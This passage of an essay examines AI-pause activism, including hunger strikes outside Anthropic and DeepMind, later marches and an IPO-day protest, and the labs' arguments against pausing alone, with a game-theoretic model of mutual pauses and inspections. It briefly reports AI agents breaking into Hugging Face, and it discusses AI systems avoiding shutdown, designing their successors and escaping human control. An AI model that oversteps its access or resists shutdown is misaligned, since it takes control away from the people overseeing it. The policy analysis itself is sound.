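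Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic, the company that warns most about AI's dangers, and made those warnings part of his case. He told the Standard that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". Amodei, the CEO, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he could hardly reply that the danger was imaginary. In an online discussion, a supporter of the fast gave more practical reasons for choosing Anthropic. Many of its employees care about safety, so a starving man at the entrance would cause more argument among its staff than at a less cautious company, and its leaders seemed more likely to grant a meeting. Stop AI's members had also already got into trouble at OpenAI.

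Reichstadter also had the staff in mind. He told a fellow striker the biblical story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The drawback of choosing Anthropic is that executives have a reason to say less about the danger if admitting it attracts hunger strikers and playing it down does not.

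Reichstadter had said he would continue his hunger strike until Amodei agreed to meet him. He stopped after 30 days, and Morgan reports that Anthropic never responded. In his closing statement, he blamed governments as well as the companies, accusing them of aiding and protecting a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race.

### A conditional promise in London

A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a fast outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi ended his fast after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet lasted longer but also stopped before Reichstadter did.

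Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. The Standard also attributed this condition to Reichstadter, but his own statement called on Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever anyone else did.

Under Trazzi's proposal, DeepMind would never have to stop alone. This condition answers an objection Hassabis had raised. He had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought that only the signatories would stop and that a useful pause would have to include the whole world. He also feared a compute overhang, which the condition does not address.

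Such a limited promise may achieve little. One critic told Trazzi online that the other companies were extremely unlikely to agree unless the US government made them, and that it would be better to ask Hassabis to lobby for such an order. Even if every company made the promise, development might continue. If three labs each say they will stop if the other two do, they can all keep their word either by stopping together or by carrying on while each waits for the others. For them to stop together, somebody has to name a date and check that everyone has stopped.

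The promise would still have some use. A government considering a treaty would know that the company had publicly accepted a coordinated pause, and the company would find it embarrassing to oppose one later. Trazzi also thought DeepMind might make the promise, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. There was no realistic chance that Anthropic would meet Reichstadter's demand to give up its main business.

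DeepMind did not respond publicly during the fasts, although Trazzi said some of its employees had expressed support. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright. Stop the AI Race, the campaign Trazzi later organised, points out that this was the main request of the London protest.

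Hassabis's answer was close to what Trazzi wanted, but the question was hypothetical and he did not commit his company to anything. He also said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. If so, the fast probably didn't change his mind, though it may have helped get people asking the question.

### The dispute over tactics

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had parted ways with Reichstadter and Kirchner because they wanted to break the law. She told Goldman that her approach was "democratic change through democratic means". In April 2026 that meant a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She also vets volunteers to keep extreme views out of the organisation.

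Reichstadter's model is the American civil rights movement. He cites the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which police arrested thousands of schoolchildren and the outrage helped bring about the Civil Rights Act. Stop AI, by contrast, was a small group, most of whose members had once shared a house in West Oakland, and the arrests at OpenAI did not turn the public against the police or the company. Birmingham's campaigners also wanted things that the city's shops and officials could grant, such as desegregated lunch counters, whereas no one company can end a worldwide AI race.

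Hunger strikes are legal, but these divided even people who worry about AI. The critic who argued with Trazzi said that such fasts work when the demand is just, the target must either give in or look like a villain, and the strikers have supporters and a sound strategy. He thought these strikes fell short because AI companies would not realistically give in to a few outsiders. Others worried that attention would encourage more people to harm themselves. A fast also shows how strongly someone believes something without giving others a reason to think it is true. A patient with a fatal disease could fast just as sincerely outside Congress to demand faster AI development.

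A simple calculation shows why people who fear extinction take such risks. Suppose a long fast carries a 1% risk of death. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the fast saves lives in expectation as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800 billion. Almost any protest would pass that test, including many that do no measurable good. The same reasoning would also excuse far worse acts than fasting, which is a strong reason for a movement to have fixed rules against violence instead of calculating the expected value each time. A better test is whether the protesters could do more good by spending those weeks another way, and whether they put off people who might have agreed with them.

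In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during a dispute in which, Goldman reports, he suggested abandoning the group's commitment to nonviolence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI posted a public warning about him, and he was still missing the following April.

That month somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home, and both groups faced questions because the 20-year-old suspect had posted in their online forums. Both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with violent ones.

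### From fasts to marches

Trazzi's conditional demand continued after his fast ended. On 21 March 2026 Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco and asked each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, saw dozens outside Anthropic, and Futurism put the number at nearly 200. The organisers were reacting to Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment to pause from its responsible scaling policy.

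The demand appealed to people who disagreed about much else. Nate Soares and representatives of PauseAI joined the coalition, and so did Stop AI, even though it wants a permanent ban. The writer Robin Sloan joined a second march in July, from OpenAI to Anthropic. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed home if the theme had been that AI is bad, but he admired the "elegance" of asking for a conditional promise.

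Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." He didn't say how, and enforcement is the hardest part. Later, after Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention to control the pace of AI and Washington had not acted, Trazzi announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall. The marchers would ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Such unilateral restraint by a city could disrupt several leading companies at once, since their offices are there, but they could move the work elsewhere, and rivals abroad would be unaffected.

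### The day Anthropic went public

More than 100 people demonstrated in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading after the largest public offering in history. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, 2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* reports that the crowd wanted to remind the public that the company had invoked the end of the world on its way to a lucrative offering.

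The protesters' concerns ranged from a possible AI bubble to labs doing research with models they can't control. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic says on its website that RSI is not inevitable but could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company had also disclosed in its IPO filing that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against RSI.

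The crowd included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic had replied to that accusation at the time, though it did not reply to the hunger strikers of 2025. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and pointed to its safeguards and testing. The spokesperson acknowledged the risks but did not explain why Anthropic should be allowed to take those risks on other people's behalf, which is what Reichstadter had asked.

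### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Four days after the offering, on 23 November, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. A photograph from the eighth day shows him with a sign that expands RSI as "Really Stupid Idea". A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving, several others sat with him at a table of empty plates.

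TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) explains that any one of eight conditions would end Callender's fast. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) lists some of these demands as though Anthropic had to meet them together.

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic |
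| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty halting further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country | Governments |
| Callender finds a better use for his time, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
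| Somebody produces a credible new framework for how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| His health falls below limits he has set | Nobody in particular |

The second condition is a stronger version of what Reichstadter wanted, and Anthropic is no more likely to agree to it. The warning is a more interesting demand. Besides the heading, it would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. It would also mention how long researchers have discussed extinction and describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic could publish the warning without slowing its research, so it couldn't object that rivals would overtake it technically, though it might lose customers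 to companies that present their products less alarmingly.

Anthropic has already warned investors, in its prospectus, that AI could end humanity. Callender is in effect asking it to warn its users too. A warning would tell them more about the risk, but it wouldn't give them or anyone else a way to refuse it. If Anthropic agrees, Callender plans to make the same demand of OpenAI.

The health limits make this fast safer than an open-ended one, but they also weaken it, since a company that knows the protest will end before the protester dies can wait. Callender is relying on embarrassment instead. He said that having to go 40 days or more would be "bad press" for Anthropic (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The company did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to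 human barricades* that Callender reached his tenth day on 2 December, and observes that the movement talks about the apocalypse much more readily than it takes drastic measures.

### Attention and conduct

The fasts attracted attention. In 2025 Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered three men with folding chairs and signs, and several technology sites covered Callender within five days. But the crowds have stayed small. The protest on the day of the offering was probably no bigger than the one in March, even though the share sale was a record and a well-known defector from Anthropic attended. Most Americans tell pollsters they want superhuman AI stopped or proved safe first, but hardly any have come to a protest.

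Changes in what the companies do are much harder to find. Anthropic did not stop developing Claude, and within five months of the end of Reichstadter's hunger strike it had removed its commitment to pause. Futurism judged in March 2026 that the strike had failed to pause Claude's development.

The companies began to talk differently that summer. On 28 July, more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to verifiably slow AI development if necessary. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Amodei among the signatories. Semafor reports that Hassabis called for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for the labs to coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. These proposals are much closer to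 Trazzi's demand than to Reichstadter's because they would slow everyone together, but they ask for less than Trazzi did. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause".

The protesters had been asking for something like this for almost a year, but the attack on Hugging Face that same month explains it better than their protests do. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he began to say that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare. The protests may have influenced employees in ways that outsiders can't see, and some of those who signed the letter had walked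 past a hunger striker on their way to work. But the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and no blockade, march or hunger strike has yet made any lab do that.

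## The labs' reply that stopping alone would not help

No protest has made a lab stop, and the labs have a ready explanation of why none of them should stop alone. A company that did so would leave the work to its rivals and change little else. Pieced together from Anthropic's documents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one careful lab stops, its rivals carry on.
2. Powerful AI then arrives almost as soon, with the same benefits and at least the same dangers.
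3. The lab that stopped can no longer study the strongest models, set an example for other companies or carry much weight with lawmakers.
4. So the world ends up more dangerous than if the lab had kept going.

The third step goes back at least to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where Anthropic argued that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. Anthropic admitted that this posed a difficult trade-off, since safety research on large models could also speed up dangerous technology. Amodei supplies the first two steps in his 2026 essay. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody was probably bound to build it once humanity had invented the transistor.

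If rivals would deliver the cures anyway, the case for a careful lab to keep building AI depends on its net effect on risk. The lab lowers risk through its influence but raises it by helping to speed up the whole field.

Suppose that Anthropic's presence brings superintelligence forward by three months. If a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, as Stephen McAleese guessed, losing those months adds a quarter of a point, which a little influence would offset. In Li Gan's scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of later danger. Three more months would then cut the risk from 75% to about 66%, so Anthropic's influence would have to lower the risk by nine points to make up for losing them. Nobody has measured either effect.

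### The promise Anthropic withdrew

For more than two years, Anthropic seemed to have promised to stop alone if necessary. Its first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, required safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability, whatever other companies did. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had presented some of them as Anthropic's own commitments.

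Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were out before they ended.
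- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground in Washington.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last reason is a strange one for dropping a promise to wait, because the promise mattered most when a lab could build a dangerous model but not secure it. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and that it preferred to be open about the problem. That is more honest, but either way the company goes on training models that it would have held back under its old policy.

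Holden Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the change, he writes that he saw no plausible way to meet the old requirements in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years.

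Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. The 2023 proposal he worked on with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, already let a developer keep going if reckless rivals raced ahead, provided it had exhausted other ways of stopping them and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly.

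He argues against a lone pause because he expects a long period in which a lab can't show that its models are safe or convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that stopped during that period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that stopping alone might someday be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want Anthropic committed to it in advance.

This argument is better than the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing, because it identifies circumstances in which one would achieve something. But it may underrate the effect of a sacrifice. For years, governments have heard warnings about extinction from AI executives who kept building AI. A leading lab that gave up its next model and the revenue from it would be harder to dismiss, even if its evidence was ambiguous.

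Under its new policy, Anthropic still makes two conditional promises about models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will match their safety measures, and delay if necessary.

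Neither promise applies to a close race against one careless rival. A safety-focused lab would feel the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic thinks such a race is likely enough to plan for. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can pause whenever it sees fit, and it wrote in the July version of the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. A company is always free to pause, so this adds little to Anthropic's promises.

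The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was better for Anthropic to break its commitments openly than to break them quietly later. He endorsed another reader's summary that Anthropic had stopped pretending to have red lines at which it would pause alone.

### What critics ask of a lab that won't stop alone

A lab that refuses to stop first could still promise to stop if the others do. Michaël Trazzi asked for this promise, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came close to making it in January. Semafor reports that Hassabis and Amodei have suggested no company can slow down without regulators, which is an argument for making such a promise conditional. A serious promise would name the companies that must join, the kind of training that must stop, the date and the inspectors.

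Whether promises like this could work depends on what the labs want. If each would rather see everyone stop than see everyone race, and none would exploit the others' restraint, they mainly need reassurance, and public promises provide some. If each would gain by racing while the others waited, they also need inspections and penalties. If even one leading company prefers the race to a pause for everyone, the condition will never be met without government pressure. Karnofsky may have something like this in mind when he says he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Even then, lawmakers could see from the public promises which company was holding out.

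Critics also ask what Anthropic has achieved with its influence, which is its main reason for staying in the race. Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from leading developers. These rules require companies to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them, but they don't stop anyone from building a more powerful model. Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but by its own account this has largely failed. A lab that wanted to partly answer the critics could lobby for a treaty and let them judge it by the results.

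A lab's influence on its rivals can also do harm. If rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy in 2023, they may copy its retreat in 2026, and Karnofsky says he hopes other companies will make similar changes. The influence that could start a race to the top can also feed an ordinary race, because each stronger Claude gives competitors a product to match and investors a reason to fund the attempt.

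Finally, the reply does not apply to what most of the movement asks for. Guido Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop alone, but PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly ask governments for a treaty, under which no lab would have to stop alone. The labs need a separate argument against a treaty, and it is usually about China.

### The China objection

Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He says AI is worth too much to them, economically and militarily, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal. He fears that an autocracy with the most powerful AI could subjugate everyone else, so he sees a conflict between taking time to build AI safely and keeping democracies ahead.

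He does see room for what he calls "slight moderation". The democracies could deny the autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which might set the autocracies back by a few years. The democracies could then spend some of that time building more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even this.

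A supporter of a pause can accept the plan and ask why the democracies shouldn't use the time it gains them to pause. If export controls gave them a three-year lead, they would still be two years ahead after a one-year halt. Amodei would presumably answer that he wants a comfortable margin, and that nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. These are reasons to keep a lone pause short, but they don't rule one out.

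The objection also rests on the assumption that winning the race is safe for the winner. An AI that escaped human control would be no safer for the country that built it than for any other, so the Chinese government has its own reason to fear a race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous weapons even though they distrusted each other. Amodei's point about enforcement is true today, but the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues consists largely of ways to make enforcement possible, such as inspections and limits on chips.

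Chinese leaders may not believe the warnings about AI, or may believe them and expect to get away with cheating. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is small and the risk of foreign domination is large has a coherent reason to race. The objection shouldn't persuade people who rank the two dangers the other way round, unless they think a pause by one side would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

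### How long a leading country could stop alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this choice for a leading country and a follower six months behind. He uses the same 18-month scenario for the leader as in his study of risk ceilings, where the leader's own work at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower draws near. In a simplified version with constant speeds, a follower catches a halted leader after

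T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is six months' worth of progress, and the follower has been keeping pace by adding 0.2 months' worth of progress a month through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. Then δ is 0.8 / 6, or about 0.133, and T comes to 12 months. The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the rest, because there is less and less to copy.

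The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

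Gan then estimates the risk that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races. That estimate depends heavily on what happens when one of them finishes.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Risk if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
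| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps 5% of its computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If the winner can neutralise the other country's AI, for instance through a defensive intervention, stopping alone helps a great deal. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, and a mutual 12-month pause cuts it only slightly further, to 27%. If the winner can't, stopping alone achieves little, because the follower's AI is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The labs' reply is therefore much stronger for someone who doubts that the winner could neutralise the other country's AI.

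Sharing safety research could help in that case. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% risk after a lone pause would fall to 47%. A country that paused could publish its safety work while keeping secret its methods for building stronger models.

The last row of the table supports the labs. A risk ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up at that stage. Anthropic's worry that restraint could make the world less safe is reasonable for this kind of slowdown, but it doesn't apply to an early pause that the leader uses for safety research.

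According to Gan's equations, if the leader stopped for good at the start, the follower would keep going but finish after about 48 months, two and a half years later than the leader would have. With nobody left to copy, it would have to rely on its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of ability. If the leader instead waited three years and then restarted, the follower would overtake it for a while, but the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. These results depend on how much the follower copies, which nobody has measured directly.

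Gan also compares ways of lengthening the lead, without counting the resources they would require. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, would extend the longest safe pause from 12 months to 13.5. Using better security to halve diffusion from the leader to the follower would extend it to 15.2 months. If so, guarding the secrets of American labs could add at least as much time as the chip controls that Amodei stresses.

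All this applies to a country whose labs stop together. A single company could pause for less time before losing its lead. Anthropic's main American competitors have enormous computing power of their own, so the 4.4-month figure is probably a better guide than 12 months, and a lab with no lead would fall behind as soon as it stopped. Amodei's claim that others would build the technology "nearly as fast" is much more plausible if one company stops than if the whole United States does.

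### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, and the pause can last longer. On the assumption that the first to finish ends the danger, Gan puts the risk at 7% after a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3% after 36. The difficulty is that each country would like to cheat. He illustrates it with made-up values for what each outcome is worth to a country:

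| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The values are based on an assumed 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without inspections both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of why rivals fail to cooperate.

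Inspections can change the result, because if inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. If the probability of being caught is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%. So a fairly modest chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates this way. That chance is less reassuring for the other country, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

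Inspectors have to detect a cheating country before it catches up with the paused leader, and they have less time the longer the pause lasts. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after a year of honest pausing, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

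A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive inspections, and each country will pay no more for them than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. At Gan's assumed price, inspections stop being worth paying for when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

The date itself means little. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind it, and modest changes move it a long way:

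- At half the price of inspections, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and at twice the price it never starts.
- If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends in month 10.9.
- If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, there is no agreement at the baseline price, though at half the price one could start.

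When the calculation includes the scenario's own dangers, with a race carrying an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheats. The China objection then fails for the leader, because joining the race would be worse than letting the rival go ahead. But the leader's threat to restart is also no longer credible, so nothing deters the rival from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible again, and the agreement holds until month 10.4.

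The general finding, that a pause becomes harder to police as long as computing power keeps growing, is more robust than any of these dates. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks because the follower's computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze the follower's stock of chips would stop it from shrinking. PauseAI and Scher and colleagues both want limits on hardware, and Gan's result is a good argument for such limits, though inspectors would then have to check chip factories as well as data centres.

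*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an older essay, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause, with a moratorium on some kinds of hardware, would reduce the risk significantly. It expresses much less confidence in a Western pause on large training runs that does not restrict hardware production. Under the AI Futures Project's own plan, the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement. Such a plan would need cheaper inspections, tighter limits on chips or both.

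### How the labs' position moved in 2026

In January, Amodei called it untenable to stop or even substantially slow AI. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark that took a different view. It reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It warns that AI might come to design its own successors, and that small faults in today's models could then compound until people lose control.

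Favaro and Clark write that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They "expect" that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and there were ways to verify it. They say a lone pause "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company is in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing.

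This is close to the promise that Trazzi's marchers had asked for in March, but it is only a forecast of what Anthropic would do, and it depends on a verification system that doesn't exist. The post says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it leaves all three open. It also says that verification would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Favaro and Clark don't consider it impossible, and they cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent. Their main worry is that such systems took decades to build. Amodei had earlier written that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade the autocracies to stop.

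Some readers suspected a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging a pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering days before. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

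The timing doesn't establish what Anthropic's motives were. A real pause would hurt a company whose value depends on selling better models each year, so calling for one is an odd way to attract investors. But if nobody expects the appeal to succeed, it does the company no harm and advertises how powerful its product is. A mutual pause would also freeze the ranking of the labs, which would benefit whoever is ahead. Anthropic's motives don't determine whether a pause would be good for anyone else.

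Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The lab with the best model would stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. A rival could then use the model to build a better one, and the next rival could do the same, so Howard was wrong that the frontier would stand still "by definition". But he was right that Anthropic was using its best model to speed up the process it had warned about. It could have restricted that use on its own, without waiting for a treaty.

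Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* raised the concern that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. PauseAI argues that this infrastructure makes monitoring easier, because huge data centres are difficult to hide. Both can be right, since inspectors could find the buildings easily and still struggle to tell what the chips inside were doing.

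In July, Amodei signed the employees' letter to Washington. In October 2026, the scientist Yoshua Bengio attacked the argument about influence from the inside in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged staff who care about safety to quit.

A lab can answer Bengio's call as it answers calls to stop alone, by saying that if careful researchers leave, less careful ones will take their places. That reply is stronger for one employee than for hundreds. A company can replace one safety researcher, but people with years of experience on its models are scarce, and if many of them left together it might have to slow down. Those who left would also be free to speak. But a lab that kept building with fewer cautious people inside would be more dangerous, so the call makes sense only if the departures would slow the lab or move a government to act.

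OpenAI went further on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

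These statements show that Anthropic and OpenAI now accept that developers might have to hold back AI they could otherwise build, and that doing so could be good for the world. That weakens the argument from cures. A company that would join a verified pause accepts that safety can be worth a delay, so it can't also maintain that the deaths caused by delay make every pause wrong. It still disagrees with PauseAI about who has to move first and what counts as enough proof that others are holding back.

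The labs don't concede that one of them should stop before its rivals do, or that the present pace is already too fast for the safeguards. Meanwhile, building continues, and Gan argues that the labs' condition for slowing down becomes harder to meet as chips accumulate. If so, a lab that sincerely wants a mutual pause should seek one urgently.

The latest disagreement is about measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely ones. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned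 that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit on perplexity would do little good if a lab could stay within it while its models became much better at hacking or at designing their successors. But he was objecting to the measure, and he did not reply that limits were pointless because somebody else would ignore them. In February he had defended Anthropic's refusal to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. By December one of those competitors was proposing limits for everyone, and Kaplan was discussing how to measure them.
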